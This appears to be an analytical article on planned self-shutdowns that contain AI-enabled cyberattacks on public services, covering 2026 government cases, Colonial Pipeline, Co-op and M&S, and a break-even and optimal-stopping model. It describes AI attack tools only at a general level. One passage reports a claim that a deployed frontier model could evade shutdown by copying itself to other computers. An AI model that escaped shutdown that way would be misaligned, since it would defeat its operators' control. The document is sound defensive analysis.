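# Planned Self-Shutdown as a Way to Contain AI-Enabled Cyberattacks on Critical Services

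## What a planned self-shutdown is and why attack speed matters

In a planned self-shutdown, an operator follows a prepared plan to switch off or disconnect its own systems to limit an attack. The operator might run a hospital, a benefits office, a bank or a power grid. In autumn 2026 the European Commission, the UK Department for Work and Pensions and the Canadian government all did this in attacks they said involved AI. The public loses the service, just as it would if an intruder had turned it off, but the shutdown contains the attack, meaning it stops the intruder from reaching more systems or doing more damage. Removing the intruder's tools and stolen passwords is separate and usually slower work.

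To meet that definition, a shutdown must be prepared. An administrator who pulls cables in a panic also shuts something down, but hasn't worked out which cables matter, who may pull them, or how to reconnect them.

Operators of critical services run two kinds of computer systems. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, databases, payroll and websites. Operational technology (OT) controls physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. An IT outage delays payments and letters, while an OT outage can leave a town without water. Many operators link the two, for instance so that the billing system can read the meters, which may let an intruder in one get into the other.

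### From blocking an account to stopping the service

An operator under attack has a range of options. From mildest to most drastic, they are:

1. Block one account. The operator disables a login, or revokes a credential (a password, key or token that proves identity) that the intruder has stolen. Everyone else keeps working. The measure fails if the intruder holds a second credential.
2. Cut remote access. The operator closes the routes by which staff and suppliers connect from outside. People on site carry on, but a supplier who maintains equipment from a distance cannot.
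3. Isolate a network. Isolation means cutting a system's connections to other networks while it keeps running. A water plant can go on pumping in isolation if its staff can run it from the control room and do without data from head office.
4. Stop the service. The operator switches the systems off, and the public goes without until they come back.

Other industries have used planned interruptions for much longer. A trading circuit breaker is an exchange rule that pauses trading when prices move by a set amount. The pause gives traders time to find out why prices moved, and because the exchange sets the amount beforehand, nobody has to argue for a halt during a crash. Grid islanding separates part of a power grid so that it runs on its own generation. Customers inside the island keep their power as long as its power stations can match their demand.

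A planned self-shutdown is different from switching off a misbehaving AI, which depends on whether the people who run the model can still stop it. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports a dispute about whether they can. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people could not "unplug" a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, answered that such models need machines that are in effect supercomputers and exist almost only in data centres. Whoever is right, a hospital with an intruder in its network can switch off only its own equipment, not the intruder's AI.

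### The steps of an intrusion, and where a shutdown still helps

Intrusions tend to have four steps: getting in, gaining wider permissions, moving between machines, and theft or damage. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from 13 November, sorts recent cases by similar stages. ARTEX is a freely available program in which AI agents probe a network for weaknesses and exploit them. Its developer said it was meant for authorised security testing, but criminals and state-backed groups have used it for real attacks since at least August 2026.

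Entry gives the intruder a foothold on one machine or account. The FBI lists stolen remote-access credentials, web pages that accept file uploads from anyone, and the accounts of suppliers the victim's network already trusted as ways in. Blocking the account or taking down the exposed server may stop the attack at this stage with little disruption. But the intrusion is hard to notice in time, because a login with a genuine password looks like a staff member's.

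Next the intruder goes from ordinary access to administrator privileges. One technique on the FBI's list is to steal the key a Windows network uses to sign login tickets. With that key the intruder can forge a ticket in anyone's name, so blocking a single account does very little. The operator then has to isolate the network and replace the key. A plan that relies on blocking an account, the mildest option, therefore has to act before the key is stolen.

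Isolation helps most while the intruder is moving between machines, because it protects every machine the intruder has not yet reached. The last step is theft or damage. Cutting the connection stops a copy in progress but cannot bring back data that has already left. It can save files that the intruder has not yet deleted or encrypted, if the operator cuts off the access the intruder is using. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details AI-Enabled Cyberattacks on Cloud Systems and Email* (2026) describes a group that used the stolen identities of cloud software to destroy resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. To stop such an attack, the victim has to revoke those identities. Switching off its office network would probably have done little, because the commands can go to the cloud provider from anywhere.

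The steps of a real attack can overlap. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), a Microsoft report, describes an attack on an internet service provider that involved an AI platform called CyberStrikeAI. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the intruder was querying subscriber records, with names, addresses and telephone numbers, about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered. Within 13 minutes, three neighbouring servers had web shells, small programs that let an outsider run commands through a web page. When direct connections to the outside failed, the intruder found a neighbouring machine that could still connect and built a relay through it within minutes. Copying data, spreading and building the relay all overlapped. The relay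 shows a risk of cutting only some connections, since an intruder who can reach a second machine can use whatever connections that machine still has.

A shutdown takes effect only after the provider has noticed the attack, decided to shut down and carried out the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider in this position needs five minutes to notice, twenty to decide and five to shut down. The shutdown would take effect at minute 30, after the first subscriber queries and very likely after the three web shells were installed. It would still have been worthwhile, because the whole attack took a few hours, according to Geller (2026) in *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms*. If the decision took no time, the shutdown would take effect at minute ten, still too late to protect the first records but perhaps soon enough to save one or two of the servers.

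### What the speed figures measure

The best-known measure of attack speed is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to a second. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the 2025 average at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, adds that the average was a 65% improvement on the year before, and that in one intrusion attackers began taking data out within four minutes of entry. If the 65% refers to speed, the 2024 average was about 48 minutes, and breakout time fell by about 40%.

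These numbers cover "eCrime", meaning intrusions for money, whether or not the criminals used AI. CrowdStrike's release also reports an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks, and its headline puts that rise next to the faster breakouts. AI may have contributed to the faster breakouts, but an average over all criminal intrusions cannot show how much.

Microsoft's evidence does concern AI. In October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) described how a group it tracks as Storm-0940 had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. Several of the attacks gained privileged access to cloud systems, and EconoTimes reports that multiple attacks did so within three hours of initial targeting. This figure is not directly comparable with the 29 minutes, because it counts from when the attackers first target a victim, before they are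 inside, to when they have elevated permissions. It also describes the quick cases, and Microsoft gives no average. An operator cannot assume three hours of warning, because some of that time may pass before there is anything inside the network to notice.

The FBI's alert repeats the figure of under three hours, but this probably comes from the same measurement as Microsoft's figure and so isn't independent confirmation. The alert cites the same source for the figure and for a compromise of customers of ConnectWise, a software supplier, which is the case in Microsoft's report.

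Google published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe they have found the first attack that AI ran from start to finish with no person involved. The system, which Google named "exploit_agent", compares widely used software before and after a vendor publishes a fix, works out the flaw from the change, then writes and launches an attack on it. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Only weeks earlier, eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reported that Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack in the wild. Google's strongest case at that time was a mass theft of credentials that attackers used AI agents to plan, build and run in under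 six hours (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*).

The new system speeds up the part of an attack that comes before entry, so we can learn little from it about breakout time. It shortens the gap between the publication of a fix and the first attack on those who have not installed it. During that gap, an operator might sensibly disconnect an exposed server even without any sign of an intruder. Kinchlow (2026), in *Google Warns of Faster AI Cyberattacks*, quotes research cited in Google's report in which eleven organisations were compromised in 26 seconds. That figure measures how many victims a campaign can hit at once, not how far the attackers got inside any of them.

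CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Google all sell security products, so they benefit from alarming numbers. Their figures still deserve attention because they see more attacks than almost anyone else, though each company counts only what its own customers and investigators come across. Even in a careful report, the evidence linking an attack to AI can be weak. In the internet provider's case, Microsoft established that the compromised servers had been communicating with a machine that hosted a CyberStrikeAI console, but said this did not show how the work was divided between the operator and the AI.

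Public alarm is even weaker evidence. As the FBI published its ARTEX alert, a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large US banks. Stanton (2026) found in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of them to ARTEX or indicated that they were related to cyberattacks or AI.

### The case that familiar controls still work

Many security professionals think the alarm is overdone, and Johnson's article cites several of them. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complains that people are using cybersecurity as an excuse for arguments about AI doom. Matt Hartman, formerly of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, says the remedies are to monitor what agents do, constrain their permissions and detect odd behaviour. These are arguments, not measurements, and most are about a different worry, that AI agents will escape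 their makers and take over the internet. They also date from September, before Google's report of a fully automated attack.

The attack reports provide better support for this view. Microsoft called the techniques in the internet provider's case "largely familiar". Its *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes attackers using the program to speed up their existing work, such as scanning networks and attacking passwords. Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, stresses that the intruders often come in through trust that organisations have already granted, which is an old problem with known remedies. According to the FBI's list, ordinary protective software on the victim's machines blocked several attempts to move to the servers that control a Windows network's logins. Automated attackers also make mistakes. After vendors fixed two flaws in the web language PHP on 21 October, hundreds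 of supposed attack programs appeared within days, and most did not work.

So the methods are mostly old, and controls that stopped them before still do. The evidence on the other side is about time. The FBI acknowledges that ARTEX makes noisy traffic, which may well set off alarms, but warns that the speed of the attack leaves defenders little time for a coordinated response. If an account lacks a permission, that limit stops a fast intruder as surely as a slow one. An alert that someone has to read and then phone a manager about may stop neither, and is far less likely to stop the fast one.

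It is hard to tell from published cases how often the first kind of control is enough. Companies seldom report attacks that fail early, for example at the login page, so the cases probably make AI-enabled attacks look more successful than they are. They are still a fair guide to the attacks that would require a shutdown, because those attacks have by definition got past the other controls.

*FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) describes a 90-day FBI campaign that addresses how quickly attackers can take control of networks with tools like ARTEX. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, advised organisations to let the core containment actions run automatically and have staff review them afterwards. Its examples are revoking compromised credentials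 and isolating affected systems, which are milder measures where a mistake locks out a few people for an hour. The advice does not extend to stopping a whole public service without a human decision, and a mistake there would do far more harm.

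## What happened when operators switched off their own systems

Within about five weeks in autumn 2026, the European Commission, the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and Canada's foreign ministry each switched off some of their own systems. Their investigations are still open and they have published little. Two older cases, at an American fuel pipeline in 2021 and at two British retailers in 2025, have a better record of what executives knew and when, because legislators questioned them afterwards. Nobody has shown that AI played a part in either case.

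### The European Commission

The Commission, the EU's executive arm, detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 26 October after an initial investigation, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The public learned of it only on 19 November, when Politico broke the story and Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed it. Regnier said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but would not name it. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified the tool as ARTEX.

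The Commission took down several applications as a "protective and preventive measure", according to Regnier, who did not list them (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that for several days officials could not open Sysper, the staff platform for salary information, leave requests and timesheets. They also had trouble with MyPMO, which handles claims for medical expenses. Nobody has said whether the Commission switched these two systems off or the attack disrupted them. Outlook email reportedly kept working.

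The disruption lasted about ten days, though *Κυβερνοεπίθεση στην Κομισιόν* (Nikitas, 2026), a Greek report that follows Politico's, puts it at more than ten. Neither report gives its start or end date. By 19 November, four weeks after detection, the Commission had restored most but not all of the applications.

Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of "a data breach affecting Commission staff as a whole". That does not rule out a breach affecting some staff. Regnier said the Commission had informed those affected in line with standard practice, but the main civil servants' union criticised senior managers for letting staff learn of the breach from the press (Euronews, *Commission staff angered by lack of communication on cyberattack*, 2026). Both may be right if the Commission told only the people whose data it knew to be at risk.

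Regnier said the Commission had contained many elements of the campaign, but would not confirm that the attack was over or say how large it was. The most important missing fact for learning from the case is when the applications went down. If the Commission shut them down on 22 October, it acted on a suspicion that took four more days to confirm. If it waited for confirmation, the intruder had those four days to move around, far longer than the average breakout time. Politico also reported that the Commission's highest internal crisis body met urgently in early November, so the shutdown may have come even later.

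A further outage on 3 December was probably unrelated. Staff lost several services that morning, this time including Outlook. Euronews' *EU Commission officials unable to work as internal system shuts down* (2026) carried tags for cyberattacks and AI, but Regnier attributed the outage to overnight maintenance, according to Илюхин's *В Еврокомиссии сообщили о сбое в работе компьютерных систем* (2026), a report on a Russian state news site.

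### The Department for Work and Pensions

The DWP, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people in Britain, detected an intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). Shortly after eight the next morning, the department announced in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) that it had already taken some online services offline "as a precaution". The decision took one night at most, though the department has not said exactly when it was made. The following Monday, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools had enabled the attack, but he did not name them.

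Of the 2026 cases, the one at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions comes closest to the definition of a planned self-shutdown. In a written answer to a question that the MP Ann Davies tabled on 1 December, the minister Lilian Greenwood wrote that the department had followed "well-rehearsed plans" and had taken the affected services offline as "part of a planned response to incidents like this" (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

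People could no longer reach the online services for pensions, Universal Credit (the main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work) and Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. On the Friday, the department had given no date for restoring them (Kelly, *DWP cyber attack*, 2026). Its internal systems also went down, but it restored them the same day and officials could start work again. This detail comes from Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026), which its newsroom produced with AI tools from reports by the BBC, the Guardian and the Independent, so it deserves a little caution.

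Regular payments continued at about 2.5 million a day. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, said the department clears payments several days in advance. It could therefore do without some of its systems for a few days and still pay every pension. But advance clearing did not cover everyone. Insiders told the Guardian that tens of thousands of manual payments were due early the next week and that staff would have to process them over the weekend. Some claimants reported late payments, which the department is understood to believe had other causes.

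Universal Credit came back online after six days, and other services later. *UK DWP Cyberattack Disrupts Pension and Benefits Portals* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 30 November that some of them were still disrupted. McFadden had said the department would restore a service only once it was sure this was safe. Greenwood's answer confirms that self-employed claimants can submit their earnings online again.

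The known harm fell on claimants, mostly as lost time and worry. The 8.4 million people on Universal Credit could not open the online journals they use to deal with the department. One graduate told the Guardian about walking to the jobcentre and back in the rain for an appointment that had been cancelled because of the outage. Self-employed claimants must report their earnings every month, so the department had them come to a jobcentre or had a case manager ring them. It also promised not to cut the benefits of people who could not attend appointments or update their details because of the attack. Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* covers missing payments, backdating new claims and avoiding scams, which suggests other problems people could face while the systems were down.

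The department said there was no evidence that anyone's personal details had been compromised, but it said this within two days of the attack. Its descriptions of the attack also do not quite match. On Saturday 28 November it described "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems", which could mean that the intruders never got in. Greenwood's answer refers to "suspicious activity within our systems", which suggests that they did. The department has not said how far they got or who they were.

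### Canada's export-permit system

Canada's government had detected unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks and believed that the attackers were using AI-enabled tools. While following up on this activity, Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, learned on 25 November of a breach in New Export Controls Online (NEXCOL), its web system for issuing export permits. According to its *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (30 November 2026), the ministry took the system offline while it put protective measures in place, tested it, and restored all its services on 28 November. The outage therefore lasted about three days at most. The ministry did not say how exporters applied for permits in the meantime.

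The foreign minister, Anita Anand, gave the first loss figures on the evening of 1 December. She said the breach had affected about 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents (Palliser Post, *Anand*, 2026; Murray, *Canadian export-control breach affected 4,600 people and organizations, minister says*, 2026). "Affected" is vague, and it is not known whether the attackers read, copied or altered the documents.

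The shutdown probably came too late to protect those documents, because the activity in Canada's networks began weeks before the ministry found the breach. It may still have prevented damage, because an intruder with access to a permit system might change records as well as read them, but nobody has said whether these intruders tried to.

The timing of the Canadian figures also matters for the British case, because a department that reports no evidence of stolen data two days into an investigation may not have finished looking. When Anand first announced the breach, five days after the ministry found it, the Canadian government did not say whether anyone had accessed or stolen information, as Gillies (2026) reported in *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline*. It published the figures a day later, three days after the system was running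 again.

Canada also announced a different use of self-shutdown. Its Office of the Chief Information Officer warned that it might take some public websites and services offline temporarily as a precaution while it installed security patches (Percival, 2026, *Canada's AI cyberattack warning*). The trigger would be a known weakness, whether or not an intruder had used it. Such a shutdown is easier to plan because the operator can choose the hour and warn the public, and it ends when the patch is installed. The government has not said which services, if any, it took down for this reason.

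*Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the US Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau, also took some of its systems offline in late November after unauthorised access to a limited number of them.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries close to half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Shortly before five in the morning on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's office network. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee a month later that the employee had alerted a supervisor in the control room, who ordered work to stop. He said staff began to shut the pipeline down at about 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles of it by 6:10.

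Colonial went from the ransom note to a full shutdown in a little over an hour. That is quick for a decision of this size, and it was possible because a supervisor on shift could give the order without asking the board. But the intruders had been in the network for at least eight days, according to Mandiant, the security company Colonial hired. They had come in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, and they had copied data and encrypted machines before anyone noticed them.

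Some smaller lines between terminals and delivery points kept running, and Colonial ran one section of the main system by hand for a while. The company restarted the pipeline on the evening of 12 May, after five days, and supplies took several more days to return to normal. Thousands of petrol stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill up. Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The US Department of Justice later recovered most of the coins, which had by then fallen in value to about $2.3 million.

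Colonial's reason for stopping the pipeline is still disputed. Blount said the company had to contain the attack and keep it from spreading to the pipeline's operational technology. CNN reported at the time, citing people briefed on the matter, that the billing system was down and the company worried that it would not know how much to charge customers. Both could be true, but they lead to different judgements of the shutdown. If Colonial stopped because it could not send invoices, it was protecting its revenue, and recording deliveries on paper might have kept the fuel moving.

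Even by Blount's account, stopping the fuel was separate from containing the intruder. Closing valves does not keep anyone from moving between computers, so Colonial also disconnected networks. Stopping the flow put the pipeline in a safe state in case someone had got into its control systems. Mandiant found no evidence that the intruders had reached those systems. With hindsight, isolating them and running the pipeline by hand might have been enough, but nobody in the control room at 5:55 could have known that.

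The company was also badly prepared to operate that way, according to its regulator. In 2022 the US pipeline safety agency proposed a fine of nearly $1 million for a series of failings in Colonial's control rooms. It alleged that the company had not planned adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this had made the national effects of the outage worse.

### Co-op and Marks and Spencer, 2025

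In April 2025 attackers impersonated staff to break into two British retailers, Co-op and Marks and Spencer (M&S), within days of each other. Criminals using the name DragonForce claimed both attacks. Co-op cut off parts of its own systems before the attackers could run ransomware, the software that encrypts a victim's files. M&S did not manage to do this. People often cite the two cases as evidence that an early shutdown is worthwhile.

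| | Co-op | Marks and Spencer |
|---|---|---|
| Announced the attack | 30 April 2025 | 22 April 2025 |
| Switched off | Remote access and parts of its back-office systems | Online orders, from 25 April, and some internal systems |
| Kept running | Shops and funeral homes | Shops |
| Recovery | Stock ordering from mid-May | Some online orders from 10 June; click and collect in August |
| Customer data taken | Contact details of all 6.5 million members | Contact details and order histories; number not published |
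| Company's estimate of lost profit | About £120 million for the year | About £300 million, before insurance and cost savings |

Co-op fared better than M&S on nearly every measure. Its customers found empty shelves for a few weeks because it could not order stock normally, while M&S went 46 days without online clothing sales. Co-op's losses equalled roughly 1% of its annual sales of about £11 billion, and M&S's equalled roughly 2% of about £14 billion.

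An early shutdown is only one of several explanations for Co-op's smaller loss. The same outage would have cost M&S more because it made about a third of its clothing and homeware sales online, whereas Co-op mostly sells food in small shops. The loss figures also cover different things. M&S estimated its loss before subtracting anything it could recover, and it later received £100 million from insurers, while Co-op reported the expected effect on its profits for the year.

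Co-op also had a warning, because M&S had made its attack public eight days before Co-op announced its own. Security staff at every British retailer will have been looking for the same methods. A company that spots an intruder early can shut down early, but it will also tend to lose less whatever it does next, because the intruder has had less time. Two companies are too few to separate the effect of early detection from the effect of shutting down.

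M&S also paused its online orders and moved some other processes offline to protect the business. The two cases therefore compare an earlier shutdown with a later one, and cannot show what happens to a retailer that leaves everything on.

The best evidence that disconnecting its systems helped Co-op comes from people who said they were behind the attack. They complained to the BBC that Co-op's network never suffered ransomware because the company "yanked their own plug". They may have been lying, and they were also trying to embarrass Co-op about its lost sales. But they had no obvious reason to invent a failure of their own, and their account fits Co-op's quicker recovery. The disconnection saved Co-op's machines but came too late to protect the data of its 6.5 million members.

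### Did the shutdowns work?

A shutdown worked if things would have gone worse without it, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The size of the claimed benefit also depends on what the shutdown is compared with. Suppose an intruder holds 40 of a department's 1,000 servers and takes ten more every hour, and investigators need 24 hours to find and lock every stolen account. If the department does nothing else in that time, the intruder ends up with 280 servers. If it switches everything off at the start, the intruder stays at 40, and the shutdown seems to have saved 240.

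But the department had milder options. Suppose it could have slowed the intruder to one server an hour by revoking the credentials it already knew were stolen. The intruder would then have ended up with 64 servers, and the full shutdown would have saved only 24 more. Officials who defend a shutdown nearly always compare it with doing nothing. Comparing it with the next mildest measure is more useful but harder, because it requires knowing how the intruder was moving.

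The outcomes that governments have reported do not settle the matter either. For example, the DWP's statement that there was no evidence of compromised data is consistent with three possibilities. The shutdown may have stopped the intruders before they reached any data. The intruders may never have been in a position to reach it, in which case blocking an account would have been just as effective. Or they may have taken data that investigators had not yet noticed was gone.

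Those who judged the shutdown in public had reasons to approve of it. Two days after the attack, McFadden said that the government "did the right thing by taking our systems down", but also that it was still trying to learn who was responsible and what the effects were. Debbie Abrahams, a member of the governing party who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees the department, called the decision "absolutely the right thing to do". The opposition criticised the government's defences but did not dispute the shutdown. They may all be right, and a cautious minister could hardly have said anything else that day, but the praise came before anyone had evidence to support it.

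Colonial's explanation about containment put the company in a better light than the one about invoices, and the Commission has a similar incentive. Regnier declined to describe its countermeasures, saying that disclosure could make them less effective and leave the institution more exposed. That is a fair reason for silence during an attack, but it also means outsiders cannot check whether taking the applications down helped.

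Some cases never become public. An operator that isolates a few machines, removes the intruder and reconnects by the afternoon has no outage to explain and often no duty to tell anyone. The Commission disclosed an incident that the public would otherwise never have noticed. On 30 January 2026 it detected an attack on the system that manages its staff's mobile devices, and it said that it had contained the incident and cleaned the system within nine hours, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Discloses January Cyberattack That Exposed Some Staff Data* (2026). The attackers may have seen some staff contact details.

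Nobody knows how many such cases there are. The Next Web's *EU officials were targeted on WhatsApp, an internal document shows* (2026) reports that EU institutions had eight "significant incidents" in 2026 by July, a total that became public through an internal presentation leaked to Politico. The chairman of M&S, Archie Norman, told British MPs in July 2025 that he had reason to believe two large British companies had suffered serious attacks in the previous four months without reporting them.

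The known cases probably make shutdowns look worse than they are. The best-remembered ones, such as those at the Irish health service, Jaguar Land Rover and the American payments processor Change Healthcare, dragged on for weeks or months, while quick, narrow isolations that worked go unreported. Unnecessary shutdowns go unreported too, since an operator that switched off a service for nothing has even less reason to publicize it. No success rate has been published, and one based on the known cases would be misleading because it could err in either direction.

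Operators could supply better evidence at little risk to themselves. The most useful would be a record of what the intruder tried to do after the systems were disconnected. If the attacker's tools kept calling out from an isolated server, or kept trying to log in to machines they could no longer reach, the isolation was blocking real attack activity. If the logs contain no such activity, the intruder may already have left. A timeline with the hours of entry, detection, decision and shutdown would also help. Colonial's executives gave most of those times to Congress within weeks. As of early December 2026, the Commission, the DWP and the Canadian government had given dates but no hours, and none had described what the intruders did after the shutdown.

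## Deciding whether a shutdown is worth its cost

Operators cannot observe what would happen without a shutdown, so they have to decide on estimates. They need four: p, the probability that a dangerous intrusion is under way; L, the loss if that intrusion runs unchecked; e, the share of the loss that a shutdown would avert; and C, the cost of the shutdown and the restart. The shutdown is worth its cost if

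p × e × L > C

The rule compares two expected losses. An operator that keeps running loses L with probability p, an expected loss of p × L. An operator that shuts down loses C for certain. If the intrusion is real, it also loses whatever the shutdown came too late to save, which adds p × (1 − e) × L to its expected loss. Shutting down has the lower expected loss when C + p × (1 − e) × L is less than p × L, which simplifies to the rule above.

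Dividing both sides by e × L gives the break-even probability, C / (e × L). If an intrusion is less likely than this, a shutdown costs more than it saves on average. If the break-even probability is above 100%, a shutdown is not justified even when the intrusion is certain.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a service loses £2 million for every hour it is off, a shutdown lasts 48 hours, and restarting costs £10 million. C is then £106 million. If an unchecked attack would cost £600 million and the shutdown would avert 70% of that, the shutdown would save £420 million. The break-even is 106 / 420, or about 25%.

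An operator that shut down a public service every time it was exactly 25% sure the shutdown was needed would be wrong three times out of four but would come out about even. The four shutdowns would cost £424 million, and the one that was needed would save £420 million.

The result depends heavily on C. If the essential part of the service keeps running and C falls to £30 million, the break-even drops to about 7%, assuming the smaller shutdown stops the intruder just as well. If it averted only half as much loss, the break-even would be 14%, still well below 25%.

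A six-day outage, the length of Universal Credit's, would instead raise C in the example to £298 million and the break-even to 71%. If the outage lasted more than about eight and a half days, the shutdown would cost more than it could save.

The simple rule compares a shutdown only with doing nothing. Suppose the operator could instead revoke stolen credentials and close remote access for £10 million, averting 40% of the loss. This milder measure breaks even when the probability of an intrusion is about 4%. A full shutdown would cost another £96 million and avert another 30% of the loss, or £180 million, so the extra step breaks even only at 53%. An operator that is 30% sure of an intrusion should therefore take only the milder measure, although that probability would justify a full shutdown under the simple rule.

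Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, put figures from a real case into almost the same formula. In September 2023, attackers talked their way past the help desk of MGM Resorts, a casino company, which then shut down internal servers and core systems by hand. Hossain and Calboreanu multiply an expected loss of $92.6 million by a 74% chance that the attacker succeeds, and compare the result with a containment cost of $15 million. This gives a break-even of 21.9%, which drops to 7% if containment costs $5 million and rises to 51% if it costs $35 million.

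These inputs are unreliable. The $15 million is the ransom that another casino company, Caesars Entertainment, is estimated to have paid, and a ransom is a poor guide to the cost of cutting off a network. The formula also has no equivalent of e, because Hossain and Calboreanu assume that containment averts the whole loss. The most serious problem is that they base the loss figure on MGM's losses of over $100 million, which they themselves attribute to its shutdown. Much of their L therefore belongs in C, and counting it in L makes shutting down look better than it is. Any operator that estimates L from published incidents risks the same mistake, because many of the victims had switched off their own systems.

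### What delay does to the break-even

So far e has been fixed, but in a real attack it falls as the intruder reaches more machines and copies more files. Suppose, for illustration, that e starts at 0.7 and halves every 30 minutes.

| Delay | Share of the loss a shutdown still averts (e) | Break-even, full shutdown (£106 million) | Break-even, essential part kept running (£30 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
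| None | 70% | 25% | 7% |
| 15 minutes | 49% | 36% | 10% |
| 30 minutes | 35% | 50% | 14% |
| 45 minutes | 25% | 71% | 20% |
| 60 minutes | 17.5% | Never worth it | 29% |
| 90 minutes | 9% | Never worth it | 57% |

After an hour, a full shutdown would save £105 million and cost £106 million, so it isn't worthwhile at any level of certainty. The cheaper shutdown stays worthwhile for almost two hours. Lowering C therefore also gives the operator more time to find out what is happening.

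Settling the decision in advance helps in a similar way. If it lets an operator shut down at minute 10 instead of minute 30, the break-even falls from 50% to about 32%.

Nobody knows whether 30 minutes is the right halving time. It is close to CrowdStrike's 29-minute average breakout time, but e depends on how soon the intruder reaches the systems whose loss would do serious damage. That might take days in a well-divided network and minutes in a badly divided one.

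AI makes the halving time harder to estimate. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) discusses an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents took many thousands of actions. Language models also helped the company's investigators, reducing the time for one task of reconstructing events from days to hours. The paper concludes that there is no common measure of the speed of attack and defence, so it is unknown which side gained more. An operator can still try several halving times. For example, if e halves every ten minutes, the full shutdown stops being worthwhile after 20 minutes.

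### How long to wait for better evidence

Shutting down at once is not always the best choice for an operator whose belief is above the break-even point, because it can wait, check again and shut down later. Choosing when to act as evidence accumulates is an optimal stopping problem.

In the worked example, whether the operator should wait depends on how sure it is of an intrusion. Suppose it is 30% sure, and a 15-minute check will settle the question. Shutting down now would avert £420 million in losses if the intrusion is real and cost £106 million either way, for an average gain of £20 million. After the check, a shutdown would avert only £297 million, but the operator would pay for one only if the intrusion is real. Its average gain is then 30% of £191 million, or about £57 million, so waiting is better. If the operator is 60% sure, acting now is better, with an average gain of £146 million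 compared with £115 million for waiting.

The two choices are equal at about 46%, so a quick, reliable check raises the threshold for acting immediately from 25% to 46%. If the check would miss a quarter of real intrusions, the threshold falls to about 38%. If e halves every five minutes instead of every 30, a shutdown after the check is no longer worthwhile, and the threshold returns to 25%. An operator may therefore have to act on weaker evidence in a fast attack than in a slow one.

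Hammar and Stadler (2021) worked out the general form of the answer in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*. Their defender cannot see the intruder, so it uses security alerts and login attempts to update a belief, the probability that an intrusion is under way. It can take up to three actions in a fixed order: revoke user certificates, block internet addresses that the detection system has flagged, and block the public gateway, which cuts off both the intruder and the customers. The defender gains a little for every moment the service stays up, loses much more for every moment an intruder is inside, and earns a reward for acting against a real intrusion.

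Hammar and Stadler proved that if alerts are more common during intrusions, the defender's best policy is to take each action when its belief that an intrusion is under way passes a fixed threshold for that action. The threshold never falls from one action to the next, so blocking the gateway requires at least as strong a belief as the milder steps before it. The 4% and 53% in the example above follow the same pattern.

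They then had a computer learn the thresholds and tested them on a replica of a network with 31 components. The learned policies did nearly as well as an ideal defender that knew when the intrusion began, and much better than one that acted on every alert. The policies did worse against stealthy attackers, whose alerts looked much like those of an ordinary day. Against these attackers, they more often acted before the intrusion had started.

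The attackers in that work followed a script. Hammar and Stadler let the attacker adapt in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023). The defender's best response is still a set of thresholds, but the attacker now has thresholds too, and holds off or abandons an intrusion when the defender is likely enough to act. A credible shutdown plan might therefore deter some attacks, a benefit that p × e × L leaves out. But the model assumes that the attacker can see everything the defender sees. Real intruders know less, and some want the outage, so deterrence may be weaker in practice.

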